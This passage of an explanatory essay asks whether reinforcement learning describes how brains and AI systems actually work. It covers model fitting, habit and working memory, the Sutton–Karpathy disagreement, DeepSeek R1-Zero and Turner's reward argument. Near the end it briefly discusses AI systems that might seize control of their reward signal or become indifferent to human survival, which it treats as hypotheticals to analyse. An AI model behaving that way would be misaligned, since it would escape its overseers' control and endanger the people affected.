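The higher learning rate fits better because it makes staying with A after the win more likely. Both learners value A at 0.16 after the loss, so they predict the last choice equally well. A computer repeats this calculation over hundreds of choices for many combinations of learning rate and noise, and keeps the combination that fits best.

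Researchers then compare models. Extra parameters nearly always improve the fit, so they either penalise each parameter or test the models on choices that were not used for fitting. Under the Akaike information criterion, a common penalty, a new parameter improves a model's score only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. The comparison shows only that the winning model did better than the others the researchers included.

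### Is a learning rate a trait?

Developmental psychologists study how learning rates change with age, psychiatric researchers look for parameters that are associated with a diagnosis, and others match parameters to brain regions. Eckstein, Wilbrecht and Collins (2021), in *What do reinforcement learning models measure?*, collected examples of such interpretations, including some of their own, and argued that they claim too much. A good fit shows that people *could* have used the algorithm, but infinitely many other algorithms would fit the same choices equally well.

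If a learning rate is a trait, a person should have roughly the same one in different tasks. Eckstein, Master and colleagues tested this in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (2022). The 291 participants, aged 8 to 30, each did three learning tasks in one session. For each task, the researchers compared many models and used the best one.

| Task | Mean learning rate after positive outcomes | Mean learning rate after negative outcomes |
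|---|---|---|
| Learn which of two flowers each of four butterflies prefers. The right flower pays 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%. | 0.22 | fixed at 0 |
| Find the box with the gold coin. The good box pays 75% of the time and changes sides without warning. | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Learn which of three buttons goes with each of two to five pictures. Feedback is always correct. | 0.07 | 0.03 |

In the same people, one reward would move an estimate from 0 to 0.77 on average in the box task but only to 0.07 in the picture task. Parameters differed more between tasks than between people doing the same task.

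The people who learned fastest in one task could still be the fastest in another, and this was partly true of learning from positive outcomes. People with higher rates in the butterfly task tended weakly to have higher rates in each of the other two tasks, but rates in the box and picture tasks did not predict each other. Noise followed the same pattern and generally fell with age in all three tasks. The rate of forgetting in one task did not predict the rate in another. Learning from negative outcomes was the least consistent. Its rate fell to a minimum at about ages 13 to 15 in the box task but rose towards adulthood in the picture task, so the age trend in either task could not be generalised to the other.

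Noisy estimates could produce such disagreements, so Eckstein's team also simulated people who each kept the same parameters in every task. Using the same analysis, the team found that the simulated people's estimated parameters agreed across tasks. On most comparisons, the real participants' parameters agreed much less.

These results are compatible with people having a value-learning mechanism, since a sensible learner should adjust quickly when the coin keeps changing boxes and should ignore a bad result from a flower that is right only 70% of the time. The fitted learning rate therefore depends on both the person and the task. It also reflected several processes, since measures of working memory from the picture task helped to predict learning rates in the butterfly task. The learning rate was fairly consistent as a summary of what people did. In both the butterfly and the box tasks,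 a high learning rate after positive outcomes went with a tendency to repeat a choice that had just been rewarded.

### Making working memory fail

Someone who remembers that the left button was correct for the cat will press it next time, and fitting a model without memory to such choices will produce a very high learning rate. The picture task can separate working memory from slower learning because working memory, which holds information in mind for a short time, has room for only a few items. People can remember the answers for two pictures but not for six, so whatever learning remains with six should be mostly the slower kind.

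For years the standard explanation of this task was a mixture of working memory and reinforcement learning, which Anne Collins had helped to develop in 2012. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) reanalysed seven datasets and rejected the reinforcement-learning part of that explanation. The datasets covered 594 people, including children, healthy adults and patients with schizophrenia. In six of the datasets, participants saw each picture 10 to 15 times, pressed one of three keys, and learned whether they were right. The number of pictures in a block ranged from two to five or six.

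Collins examined which wrong keys people pressed. Each picture has two wrong keys, and a learner that corrects its values should lower the value of a wrong key every time it fails. People's errors should therefore usually be the ones they have made less often before. They were when there were few pictures. In four of the five datasets with six pictures, however, people's earlier errors no longer affected which wrong key they pressed. In two datasets, errors late in learning even tended to be the ones people had already made more often. Random pressing can't explain this, because enough of it to hide the pattern would also have made people much less accurate than they were.

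The mixture of working memory and reinforcement learning learned at about the right speed, but it always avoided old mistakes too well. The reason is in how the mixture works:

chance of a key = w × (chance from working memory) + (1 − w) × (chance from the slow process)

The weight w shrinks when the number of pictures exceeds memory's capacity. If capacity is three and w is 0.9 for small sets, w falls to 0.45 for six pictures. Memory still contributes almost half of the decision, and it makes people less likely to repeat errors. This effect would remain even if the slow process learned nothing from errors. To cancel it, the slow process has to make people more likely to repeat their mistakes.

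Collins therefore tried a slow process that treats every outcome as a success:

new strength = old strength + learning rate × (1 − old strength)

Suppose someone presses the same wrong key twice for a picture. There are three keys, so each key's strength starts at one third, and the learning rate is 0.1.

| Slow process | At the start | After one error | After two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value learning | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.270 |
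| Value learning that ignores errors | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Habit | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.460 |

The mixture of working memory and habit fitted best in all six datasets and reproduced the errors. In the best-fitting version, both parts learned more slowly after errors, but the habit still strengthened after an error, as it did after a success. In the seventh dataset, from 34 people, the correct key was rewarded only 92% or 77% of the time, which should favour gradual learning from reward. The best model there also combined a memory that used outcomes with a slow process that did not use them.

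This habit is close to Thorndike's law of exercise and to the habits in Spence's later theory, which grew through practice alone. Loosemore's "single wire with a strength number on it" also describes it fairly well, except that reward does not affect the number.

### How two poor learners make a good one

Neither process would be enough alone. The habit process repeats what the person has done regardless of the outcome, so if the first few presses are wrong, it strengthens the wrong key. In Collins's simulations of a choice between two options, habit alone chose the better option no more often than chance, however much better that option was. Working memory uses outcomes, but it holds too few of them and loses them too soon to handle more than a very small set.

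Suppose option A pays 80% of the time and option B pays 20%. A learner with a very crude memory stores only the last outcome of each option. It picks the option whose last outcome was better and guesses when they are equal. In the long run, it chooses A 80% of the time, but it never settles on A, because a single failure of A can send it back to guessing.

Suppose we now add a habit with a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting strength of 0.5 for both options. If memory leads the person to choose A on 16 of the first 20 trials, the habit's strength rises to about 0.91 for A and 0.67 for B. The habit now favours the better option, although its equation contains no reward, because it has in effect copied the choices that memory produced. It will continue to favour A when the person no longer recalls which option is better. Collins found that even when memory contributed only half of each decision,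 the habit came to favour the better option in much the same graded way as a value learner.

The person as a whole therefore solves a reinforcement-learning problem. Rewarded actions become more frequent, as the law of effect requires, and a value-learning model will fit the choices well. In a task with two options, a researcher would be unlikely to notice the mistake, because seeing which wrong option the person avoids requires at least two wrong options, and this task has only one.

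Whether the parts are "not reinforcement learning" depends partly on definition. Collins's equation for working memory also uses a prediction error to move a stored number towards the latest outcome, with a learning rate of 1 after correct answers. Collins doesn't count it as reinforcement learning because standard reinforcement-learning models don't have a small capacity or forget within a few trials. Someone with a broader definition could say that people do learn values, but keep them in a small store that fades quickly. The experiments are clearer evidence against a slowly learned, lasting record of value, which most researchers had taken the model to measure.

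Collins also tested a model that combined memory, habit and value learning. It reproduced the error pattern but did not improve the fit, so value learning could be present but contribute too little to detect. The dopamine circuit might learn values without having much influence on this kind of task. Other versions of reinforcement learning might also explain the errors. All seven datasets come from variants of one experiment. In some related experiments, researchers tested people much later, when working memory could no longer help, and the results agreed with standard accounts of reinforcement learning.

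### Six hundred thousand choices

Standard models also fell short in a quite different experiment. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026), 862 people chose among four options whose payoffs drifted between 1 and 100 points over 150 trials. The best of many reinforcement-learning models had six adjustable parameters and correctly predicted 60.6% of the choices made by people whose data were not used to fit it, compared with 25% for random guessing. A neural network with few built-in assumptions predicted 68.3%.

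To find out what the standard model lacked, the researchers replaced its parts one at a time. They first kept its layout, in which an option's new value depends only on its old value and the latest reward, and let a neural network learn the formula. The network could have learned almost any formula, but it learned nearly the same linear rule as the standard model and predicted 60.8% of choices. So the standard rule is about the best possible if people keep one running value per option. Letting the formula take account of the other options raised the figure to 65.4%. Adding a separate memory for the history of rewards and choices raised it to 68.3%, matching the unrestricted network.

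That last model keeps no running values and calculates no reward prediction errors. It converts the latest reward directly into a value, and its memory of earlier rewards determines how sensitive the conversion is. Parts of that memory still build up gradually as rewards arrive, so the model still learns incrementally, but this learning provides the context for judging a reward.

Participants were more likely to repeat an option whose payoff had risen than one whose payoff had fallen, and a running value fails to capture this. Suppose one option pays 70 and then 50, while another pays 30 and then 50. With a starting value of 50 and a learning rate of 0.5, the values end at 55 and 45, so a model that relies on them should be more likely to repeat the option whose payoff fell. The model with the richer memory reproduced the participants' behaviour, and its memory also predicted how quickly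 they responded, although it had not been trained on response times.

### Letting a computer look for the model

Researchers usually start with a reinforcement-learning model and add to it, so they may find reinforcement learning only because they never considered other kinds of model. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) instead fitted small neural networks to eight datasets from monkeys, rats, mice and people. These networks carry only a few numbers from one trial to the next, so a person can examine how they work. They predicted choices better than classical models that carried equally many numbers, though they had far more adjustable parameters, typically 40 to 80 in the smallest networks compared with 2 to 10 in the classical models.

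The network for one monkey behaved a lot like model-free reinforcement learning. Unexpected rewards changed its preference most, and unrewarded choices moved it towards indifference. But the effective learning rate depended on how strong the preference already was. And when an action went unrewarded, its value drifted towards the value of the other action, whereas standard models of forgetting let it drift to zero. Adding this drift to an ordinary reinforcement-learning model made it predict almost as well as the network. Larger networks, with 5 to 20 units, fit the human data best.

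Ji-An and colleagues also trained an artificial network to maximise reward in a two-step task. The network's internal changes from trial to trial looked much more like Bayesian inference, in which a learner revises the probability that one option is currently the good one, than like model-based reinforcement learning. Earlier researchers had taken the behaviour of such networks as evidence of the latter.

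Another approach searches for short computer programs that predict choices. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write and repeatedly alter programs, keeping the best predictors. These programs beat the leading hand-made models for all three species studied. *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2025), which studied rats, found that the search did better when the language model's instructions suggested reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is therefore a useful starting point, but a program's resemblance to it may come from the instructions or from the language model's training data. A plain neural network still predicted the rats' choices better than any of the programs.

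*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* extends the search to five datasets and favours programs that are simple as well as accurate. Its best-fitting programs outperformed the hand-made models on every dataset, and the simpler ones have recognisable links to existing theories. *Data driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans* describes an automated search for equations, which produced a nonlinear form of reinforcement learning. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) adds checks that human modellers usually make, so the search does not depend on fit alone.

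These searches often find models that resemble reinforcement learning, with preferences that rise after reward and fade without it, but they seldom find the textbook version. They also select models by how well they predict behaviour, so a program that predicts better is a better hypothesis about the mechanism and still needs testing.

### How a good fit does on the four tests

A good fit to choices does not by itself pass any of the four tests for a mechanism. It comes closest to passing the comparison with rival models, but only against the rivals that were tried. The mixture of working memory and reinforcement learning had beaten simpler models for more than a decade before Collins tried a rival with a habit that ignores outcomes. Predicting the choices of people left out of the fitting is only a mild version of the test in new conditions, because the task is the same. When Eckstein's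 team changed the task in 2022, most parameters did not carry over well.

Choices alone cannot show whether a value corresponds to an identifiable state of the brain, or what would happen if someone altered that state. Scanning people's brains while they choose provides limited help, because researchers often use the fitted model to decide which signals to look for. If what the model calls a value is really a habit, they may find a brain signal related to the habit and report it as a signal of value. The mouse experiments avoid this problem by intervening on dopamine directly, but they can't establish that the same circuit makes a student press the right key when shown a picture of a cat.

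This is much what Loosemore said about the model of marriage with two parameters. The evidence here also supports his objection to extra machinery, since working memory explains most of what people learn in small sets, and in Collins's account it is the only part that responds properly to success and failure. The evidence supports the comparison with epicycles less well, because Collins gave the reinforcement-learning models separate learning rates for errors, forgetting, a bias towards favourite keys and several other additions, and they still could not reproduce the mistakes people made with six pictures.

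## Why do AI researchers disagree about whether humans use reinforcement learning?

In 2025, two prominent AI researchers took opposite views on the Dwarkesh Podcast about whether humans use reinforcement learning. On 26 September, Richard Sutton, who invented many of the field's main methods, said that people, like all animals, learn basically by prediction and by trial and error. On 17 October, Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, said that humans don't really use reinforcement learning. Both were talking about how learning works inside an animal, not just about whether rewarded actions become more frequent, so Loosemore's distinction between describing a mind and running it can't explain their disagreement by itself.

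### Sutton's squirrel

In *Richard Sutton*, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that children start by imitating other people. Sutton disagreed, saying that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them which movements to make. A baby may want to reproduce a sound it has heard, but it has no example of the muscle movements that would produce it. Sutton said that animals see one event follow another and see what happens when they act, but never get examples of the correct action. He dismissed school as a late exception, because squirrels learn about the world without it. He thought that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

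Patel replied with an argument from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting a seal in the Arctic and preparing it safely takes so many steps that nobody could work them all out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but called such copying "a small thing on top" of trial and error and prediction.

He also said that psychologists recognise no basic learning process called imitation, but psychologists are less united than that suggests. In 1961 Albert Bandura and colleagues found that nursery-school children who had watched an adult attack an inflatable doll often copied the attacks, though nobody had rewarded them. Children might build this ability out of simpler kinds of learning, as Sutton's view requires, but this sort of imitation is hardly an extreme case.

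Even Sutton believes that animals learn from more than reward. His standard agent has a policy, a value function, a component that identifies the agent's current situation, and a model that predicts the results of its actions. The agent learns the value function by TD learning. It learns the model from everything it senses, of which reward is a small but crucial part.

### Karpathy's zebra

Karpathy's main example was a newborn zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes. It has no time to learn this by trial and error, so evolution must have supplied most of the ability. Karpathy concluded in Patel's *Andrej Karpathy* that much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing. He thought that animals use reinforcement learning mostly for simple motor tasks and doubted that people use it much to solve problems. He hedged this with "roughly speaking", but Zvi Mowshowitz,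 in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, summarised him as saying that animals use reinforcement learning only for tasks that don't need intelligence.

Patel objected that the genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain. Evolution seems more likely to supply a way of learning than the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that some learning algorithms must be innate and take over after birth. The zebra is good evidence that an animal can run without practising first, but it doesn't show how the zebra learns afterwards, or how an adult human solves a problem. Karpathy's separate argument about that depends on what he means by reinforcement learning.

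### Ten years' work for one reward

Patel gave both guests nearly the same example, a founder who works on a business for ten years before finding out whether it succeeds. Sutton thought TD learning explains how she learns along the way. When she makes progress, her estimate of her chances rises, and that increase reinforces whatever she has just done.

Karpathy described reinforcement learning differently. A program makes hundreds of attempts at a maths problem, checks the final answers, and strengthens every step of the attempts that came out right, including the wrong turns. He said a human would never do this. People don't make hundreds of attempts, and when they find a solution, they review which parts of their work were good.

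Suppose the founder's estimate of success starts at 0.1. It rises to 0.3 when she signs her first customer, falls to 0.2 when a product fails, and reaches 1 when she sells the company. Under Karpathy's description, every step gets the same credit of 0.9, the final result of 1 minus her starting estimate of 0.1.

| Step | Credit under TD learning | Credit from the final result alone |
|---|---|---|
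| Signing the first customer | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| Launching the product that failed | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Selling the company | +0.8 | +0.9 |

TD learning makes the founder less likely to launch such a product again, while the other method makes her more likely to. Sutton's textbook counts both as reinforcement learning. Karpathy says that people don't learn by the other method, but Sutton wasn't proposing that method as an account of how the founder learns.

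This part of the disagreement is about definition, but settling the definition would not end it. By reviewing what happened, a founder can identify *why* the product failed, which a change in one estimate can't show. Sutton's version also requires someone who has never had a customer to make a sensible estimate for the first one, much as Loosemore's student had never been to college.

Sutton and Karpathy also disagree about how much of intelligence reward-driven learning explains. Karpathy seems to accept that part of the brain does some reinforcement learning, since he compared training language models by reward to the work of the basal ganglia, the group of brain structures that includes the striatum. Sutton accepts that much of what an agent knows does not come from reward. Their disagreement depends partly on their different aims, as Sutton is most interested in what people share with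 animals such as squirrels, while Karpathy wants to build something that can do an accountant's job.

One remaining question of fact is how much animals are born with, and the two are closer on this than they sounded. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends" and that they don't conflict in principle. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* suggests a way to combine them, in which evolution built many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex. An animal would then be born with standards for judging its errors and would learn its skills.

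The other question is whether people solve unfamiliar problems by anything like trial and error scored by reward. Collins's experiments partly support Karpathy, since her volunteers seemed to rely on working memory and habit even when learning which key went with a picture. But the experiments on mice showed prediction errors in a brain region involved in motivation, so Karpathy's phrase "motor tasks" may be too narrow.

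### Byrnes and Sennesh

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher trained as a physicist, had a similar argument with the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh, but they came much closer to agreeing. Byrnes described the argument in a comment under his post *We need a field of reward function design* (2025) and said it took place earlier that year.

Byrnes thinks that whether humans use reinforcement learning depends on how broadly one defines the term. In his view, the brain does not use it if the term covers only the algorithms that AI papers now label that way, but does if it covers anything with properties like Thorndike's law of effect. He prefers a broad sense, partly because psychologists used the term first. He also thinks that if someone published a program that learned the way the brain does, everyone in AI would call it reinforcement learning.

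According to Byrnes, Sennesh dislikes the term "reinforcement learning" because it suggests that reward is in the environment, when the brain has to construct it from internal signals, and because it suggests that the brain maximises a discounted sum of future rewards. Byrnes concluded that the two of them would more or less agree if, when talking to Sennesh, he replaced "the brain's model-based RL system" with "the brain's Bellman-solving system". "Bellman-solving" refers to Bellman's equation, which the estimates in TD learning satisfy once their errors average zero.

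Byrnes warned that Sennesh might not endorse this summary, but it fits what Sennesh has said elsewhere. In a debate described in Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 1* (2025), Sennesh argued that a model of an animal must include its internal state. He proposed that animals minimise their distance from a best course, rather than maximise reward as if it were a substance.

### What survives a change of terms

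The objection about discounted sums is more than a complaint about wording, because it can lead to different predictions. At the last debate in the same series, on 8 January 2026, Sennesh suggested that a foraging animal estimates how much net energy it gains per unit of time. Suppose one patch yields 2 units of food every 2 seconds and another yields 6 units every 5 seconds. The rates are 1 and 1.2 units per second, so an animal that maximises its rate should choose the second patch. For an animal that discounts, a stream that pays an amount every t seconds for ever is worth

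amount × γᵗ / (1 − γᵗ)

If γ is 0.53 per second, the estimate from Campbell's mice, the first patch is worth about 0.78 and the second about 0.26, so the animal should choose the first. If γ is 0.99, both rules favour the second patch. An experimenter could therefore tell the two theories apart only if the animal discounts steeply.

The moderator, Hadi Vafaii, pointed out that Sennesh's energy rate looked a lot like the value function that Sennesh wanted to abolish. Sensorimotor AI (2026) reports that Sennesh admitted this. He mainly wanted a quantity with physical units that an experimenter can measure. He complained that the usual reward function comes from a theorem, which proves that if an agent's choices are coherent, some function describes them. The theorem does not show how a brain would compute that function. Loosemore made a similar complaint, that people mistake descriptions for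 mechanisms.

Adam Lowet, who defended reinforcement learning in the series, answered that programs with explicit value functions work astonishingly well and that such functions explain learning as well as choice. Sennesh accepted this as a point about engineering but not about science. The success of these programs is weak evidence about the brain, but Lowet's case can also draw on research in mice, which has found cells that behave like stored values.

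Vafaii also asked all six debaters how much of biological behaviour standard reinforcement learning explains. Nearly all of them, including Lowet, answered between 10 and 20%. Tom Ringstrom went as high as 30%, but gave it no chance of explaining how someone decides to move to a new city and start a new career. Lowet reasoned that the basal ganglia make up only 1.5% of the human brain's volume, and that much of what people do, such as walking or reading, is not well described as maximising reward. Even the debater who defended reinforcement learning rejected the global claim, though these figures are guesses and a brain region's volume is a poor measure of its influence.

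Better definitions also cannot explain how an animal chooses its goals. Sennesh pointed out that training a monkey to look left or right already removes its choice of what to do and why. Lowet agreed, but said that nobody had yet devised an experiment to study that choice in animals. In Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis* (2026), Amitai Shenhav argues that stored policies can't be the whole answer. Even someone brushing their teeth has several goals at once and may be interrupted, and it seems far-fetched that the brain has a response ready for every combination. Shenhav also doubts that habits cover as much of daily life as people assume, which limits how far anyone can extend Collins's account of habit from pressing keys to ordinary life.

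### From the law of effect to a reward-seeking machine

Confusion about the term does the most damage when somebody reasons from human behaviour to the motives of a future AI:

1. People tend to repeat actions that have brought them reward.
2. So the brain contains a reward signal and learns from it.
3. So people try to get as much of that signal as they can.
4. So an AI built like a brain would try to get as much of its own reward signal as it could.

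The first claim describes behaviour and is broadly true. The second is about the mechanism behind that behaviour, and it does not follow from the first because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Michie's matchboxes, for example, also came to repeat winning moves. The second claim does have good support, but the support comes from experiments on dopamine.

The third claim treats a system's reward function as if it were the system's goals, which Byrnes calls a common mistake. *Human preferences as RL critic values* uses heroin as an example. The drug would strongly excite a person's reward system, but that does not mean the person prefers it. An action that a model-free learner has never taken keeps its starting value, however large the reward would be. Someone who knows what heroin does could plan to get it, but most people who know this plan to avoid it.

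The fourth claim also assumes that the AI would resemble a brain in the relevant way. Byrnes notes that the human reward function at least sometimes leads to compassion and respect for norms, so learning from reward can produce a creature that cares about others. This doesn't reassure him, because nobody knows how to write a reward function that would reliably do the same for a powerful AI, and he expects that the wrong one would make it indifferent to whether people live or die. His fear is about what particular rewards would teach, so it needs its own argument and doesn't depend on people being reward maximisers.

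Someone who accepts all four steps may worry only about an AI that seizes control of its reward signal and overlook one that has learned some other harmful aim. The chain also makes it seem that psychology has already settled what motivates trained AI systems, when researchers have to study the systems themselves to find out.

### From Hull's failure to a brain without reinforcement learning

Experiments refuted Hull's theory that all learning depends on reward. Someone might make the opposite mistake of concluding from this that reinforcement learning has failed as a theory of mechanism, and therefore that no part of the brain runs it.

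This reasoning treats Hull's equations, which had no prediction error, as the only possible mechanism. It also infers "none" from "not all", which is like concluding that the heart pumps no blood because leg muscles help push blood back to it. A neuroscientist who reasoned this way around 1990 would have seen little point in comparing dopamine neurons with a learning algorithm.

Loosemore came close to this mistake when he dismissed the evidence for reinforcement learning in the brain, though he later accepted that it happens in humans. In a related argument about AI, a critic compared the "reward hypothesis" to behaviourism and said that behaviourism had failed. The education writer Stephen Downes, who reported the argument, replied that neural networks have always eventually done what such critics called conceptually impossible. His reply is fair for machines, but it doesn't help determine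 what happens in a brain.

### Is the confusion as common as Loosemore said?

Loosemore accused people of changing the meaning of "reinforcement learning" during an argument. In these recent disputes, it is more common for two people to each use the term consistently but mean different things by it. Sutton and Karpathy each made their meaning fairly clear, and neither switched to a weaker one when challenged.

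Researchers often seem to misunderstand each other. Byrnes thinks much of the controversy about whether the brain uses reinforcement learning comes down to how broadly people define the term. At the January debate, Collins said that engineers, behavioural researchers and neuroscientists mean somewhat different things by it and so talk past each other. According to her encyclopedia article *Reinforcement Learning* (Collins, 2024), neuroscientists mean a particular brain network that uses information about reward to influence later choices.

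Some researchers also notice when a description is mistaken for a mechanism. Vafaii proposed at the January debate that all six theories could be unified because each minimises some kind of prediction error. Sennesh objected that one can describe any stable system as moving downhill on some function, so the hard part is finding out which function and how the system implements it. Vafaii agreed. Nobody has counted how often this mistake goes unnoticed elsewhere, and people who meet to debate what reinforcement learning can explain are probably more careful with the term than most.

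## If an AI is trained by reward, does it work by pursuing reward?

Engineers who train an AI system by reward know that its training uses reinforcement learning, because they wrote the training program. They can still disagree about how capable such training can make a system and whether the finished system contains anything that pursues reward. Loosemore thought training by reward would never get far beyond simple tasks.

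### Loosemore's forecasts

In *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, Loosemore wrote that the best reinforcement-learning programs could barely do what an insect can do, and that the computing power they need grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task. In his half-joking list of examples, balancing a stick takes a hobbyist's circuit board, hovering a model helicopter takes a PC, and playing Go or Atari games takes tens of thousands of processor cores. An artificial rat that could get by in the real world would need more than all the computing power on the planet, cooking a meal would need a cluster of galaxies, and becoming as smart as Winnie the Pooh would use up every molecule in the universe.

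Loosemore was much too pessimistic about at least part of what a rat does. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk over uneven ground in about twenty minutes on a single graphics card, and the learned policy also worked on the real robot. But a rat has to do more than walk, and walking is the sort of local skill for which he allowed that reinforcement learning might work.

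Language models are a harder case for him. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek took a model that had already learned to predict text, a stage called *pretraining*, and trained it by reward on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A simple program gave points for a correct final answer and for laying out the reasoning and answer in the required format, and training made the better-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek did not give R1-Zero worked examples of reasoning to copy at this stage.

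R1-Zero's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over about 5.3 million training attempts (10,400 steps of 512 attempts each). Taking its most common answer from 16 attempts raised this to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's score. Its reasoning also became longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. This is far beyond what an insect can do, so Loosemore underestimated how difficult a task training by reward could help with.

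### Why reward needs a head start

Loosemore's claim about computing power has held up better. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that training a language model by reward alone is not yet practical. A language model has so many possible outputs that one starting at random almost never earns a reward.

Their chess experiments show how bad the problem is. Their models write each move as four symbols from a vocabulary of 81, so a model that chose symbols at random would produce a particular move about once in 43 million tries. A puzzle that requires three correct moves, with no reward for getting only some right, would take about 10²³ tries. Loosemore's learner has much the same problem, because it has to find the right action by chance before anything can reinforce it.

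Shen and colleagues trained models first on human games from the website Lichess, then on examples of chess reasoning, and finally by reward on puzzles. Over the range they studied, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for reward training added roughly the same amount to a model's score. If a tenfold increase adds 10 percentage points, going from 30% to 60% takes a thousand times as much computing power. The computing power needed therefore grows exponentially with the score, much as Loosemore said, at least until the score begins to level off.

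But pretraining changes where reward training starts and how quickly the model improves. Models that predicted human games better also scored higher after the same amount of reward training, and models that had seen more games improved faster. As the total training budget grew, the best share to use for reward training also grew, from 5% to 32% for one small model. Loosemore's exponential made reinforcement learning look hopeless because he imagined it starting from almost nothing.

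### Is pretraining the "extra machinery"?

Loosemore could reply that pretraining is the extra machinery, and that the model's abilities come mainly from it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the strongest version of this case, arguing that no later training can bring out an ability that a model did not acquire in pretraining. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal proof that a family of reward methods can make no progress if the pretrained model never produces a correct answer. In R1-Zero's training, for example, if all 16 attempts are wrong and equally well laid out, they get the same score, so the training favours none of them.

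To test what a pretrained model can already do, researchers let it attempt a problem many times. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@64 is 96%. Reward training might raise pass@1 to 80% while hardly changing pass@64. That is a large improvement for a user who wants one answer. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes earlier work in which pretrained models often caught up with their reward-trained versions when both had many attempts.

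*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after reward training. Even before training, the model solved them on about a quarter of its random attempts, and solved each at least once in 64 attempts. Short training mainly taught it to format its work in a way that brought out what it could already do. Longer training also improved its reasoning modestly. *Select and Improve* (2026) likewise found that reward training mostly selected and refined reasoning patterns from pretraining, and found no new ones.

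But pass@k can make the contribution of reward look too small. A model that gets each step of a 40-step task right 80% of the time completes the whole task about once in 7,500 attempts. If reward training raises the success rate on each step to 99%, the model completes the task 67% of the time. The training has added no new kind of step, but in practice the model can now do something it couldn't do before.

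The chess experiments found both effects. On easy puzzles, reward mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened some wrong moves. This helps explain why the larger models got better at solving puzzles in one attempt but hardly improved when given 16. They also still struggled with lines of more than five moves. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) mentions ProRL, a project that reported that prolonged training made it possible to solve some problems that the pretrained model had failed in extensive sampling. Most likely, reward mainly sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence, a view that *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes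 as the current consensus.

So pretraining supplies most of the knowledge, and without it there would be little for reward to select. But Loosemore's argument holds only if reward is also unimportant enough to leave out of the explanation, and here it isn't. At the start of reinforcement learning, R1-Zero had all its pretraining but solved only 15.6% of the competition problems. Changing the reward also changed behaviour. R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the right language. The mixing decreased, but performance got slightly worse.

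AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, shows that a system can sometimes learn from reward without human examples. It became stronger than the earlier AlphaGo, which had started by imitating human play. But AlphaZero also searched ahead through possible moves, and Go provides a perfect simulator and a clear winner. Someone who agrees with Loosemore could count all of this as extra machinery, but then the objection would apply to any learning system that works, rather than to reward in particular.

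### Where reward enters the calculation

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that a system trained by reward need not be trying to get reward. His essay concerns *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a policy directly to make well-rewarded actions more likely. DeepSeek used such a method.

Suppose that a model can tackle a problem by a sound method or a faulty one, and that a single adjustable number, z, sets the chance that it uses the sound one:

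chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

At first z is −1.10, so the chance of using the sound method is 25%. The model makes 16 attempts. The 4 that use the sound method earn a reward of 1, and the other 12 earn 0. DeepSeek's method turns each reward into an *advantage* by subtracting the mean of the group's rewards, 0.25, and dividing by their standard deviation, 0.433. It then changes z in proportion to the advantage times the effect of z on the log probability of what the model did.

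| Attempt | Reward | Advantage | Effect of z | Push on z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound method (4 attempts) | 1 | +1.73 | +0.75 | +1.30 |
| Faulty method (12 attempts) | 0 | −0.58 | −0.25 | +0.14 |

The average push is 0.43. With a step size of 1, z rises to −0.67 and the chance of using the sound method rises to 34%. DeepSeek's full method also limits how far a step can move the model, but it uses reward at the same point in the calculation.

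After training, the model keeps z and discards the rewards. On a new problem, it uses z to choose a method, without receiving a reward or using one in the calculation. The model also keeps no record of how large the rewards were. Rewards of 10 and 0 would have produced the same advantages as 1 and 0, and therefore the same z.

This method also has no value function, since it compares each attempt with the others in its group rather than with a stored expectation. In that respect, R1-Zero is more like Michie's matchboxes than the tic-tac-toe program with a table of values. The method is still reinforcement learning, but the policy it produces need not contain values or prediction errors.

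Unlike an agent whose training has stopped, a person keeps learning while acting, as *Two notions of a goal* points out. The reward signal keeps arriving and changing the person's policy, which doesn't happen in a model with fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts, of which z is a toy example).

But this calculation does not show what the policy represents. A real model has billions of adjustable numbers instead of one, and they could encode a detailed representation of how graders award points. The absence of a reward signal shows only that a trained model does not need one to run.

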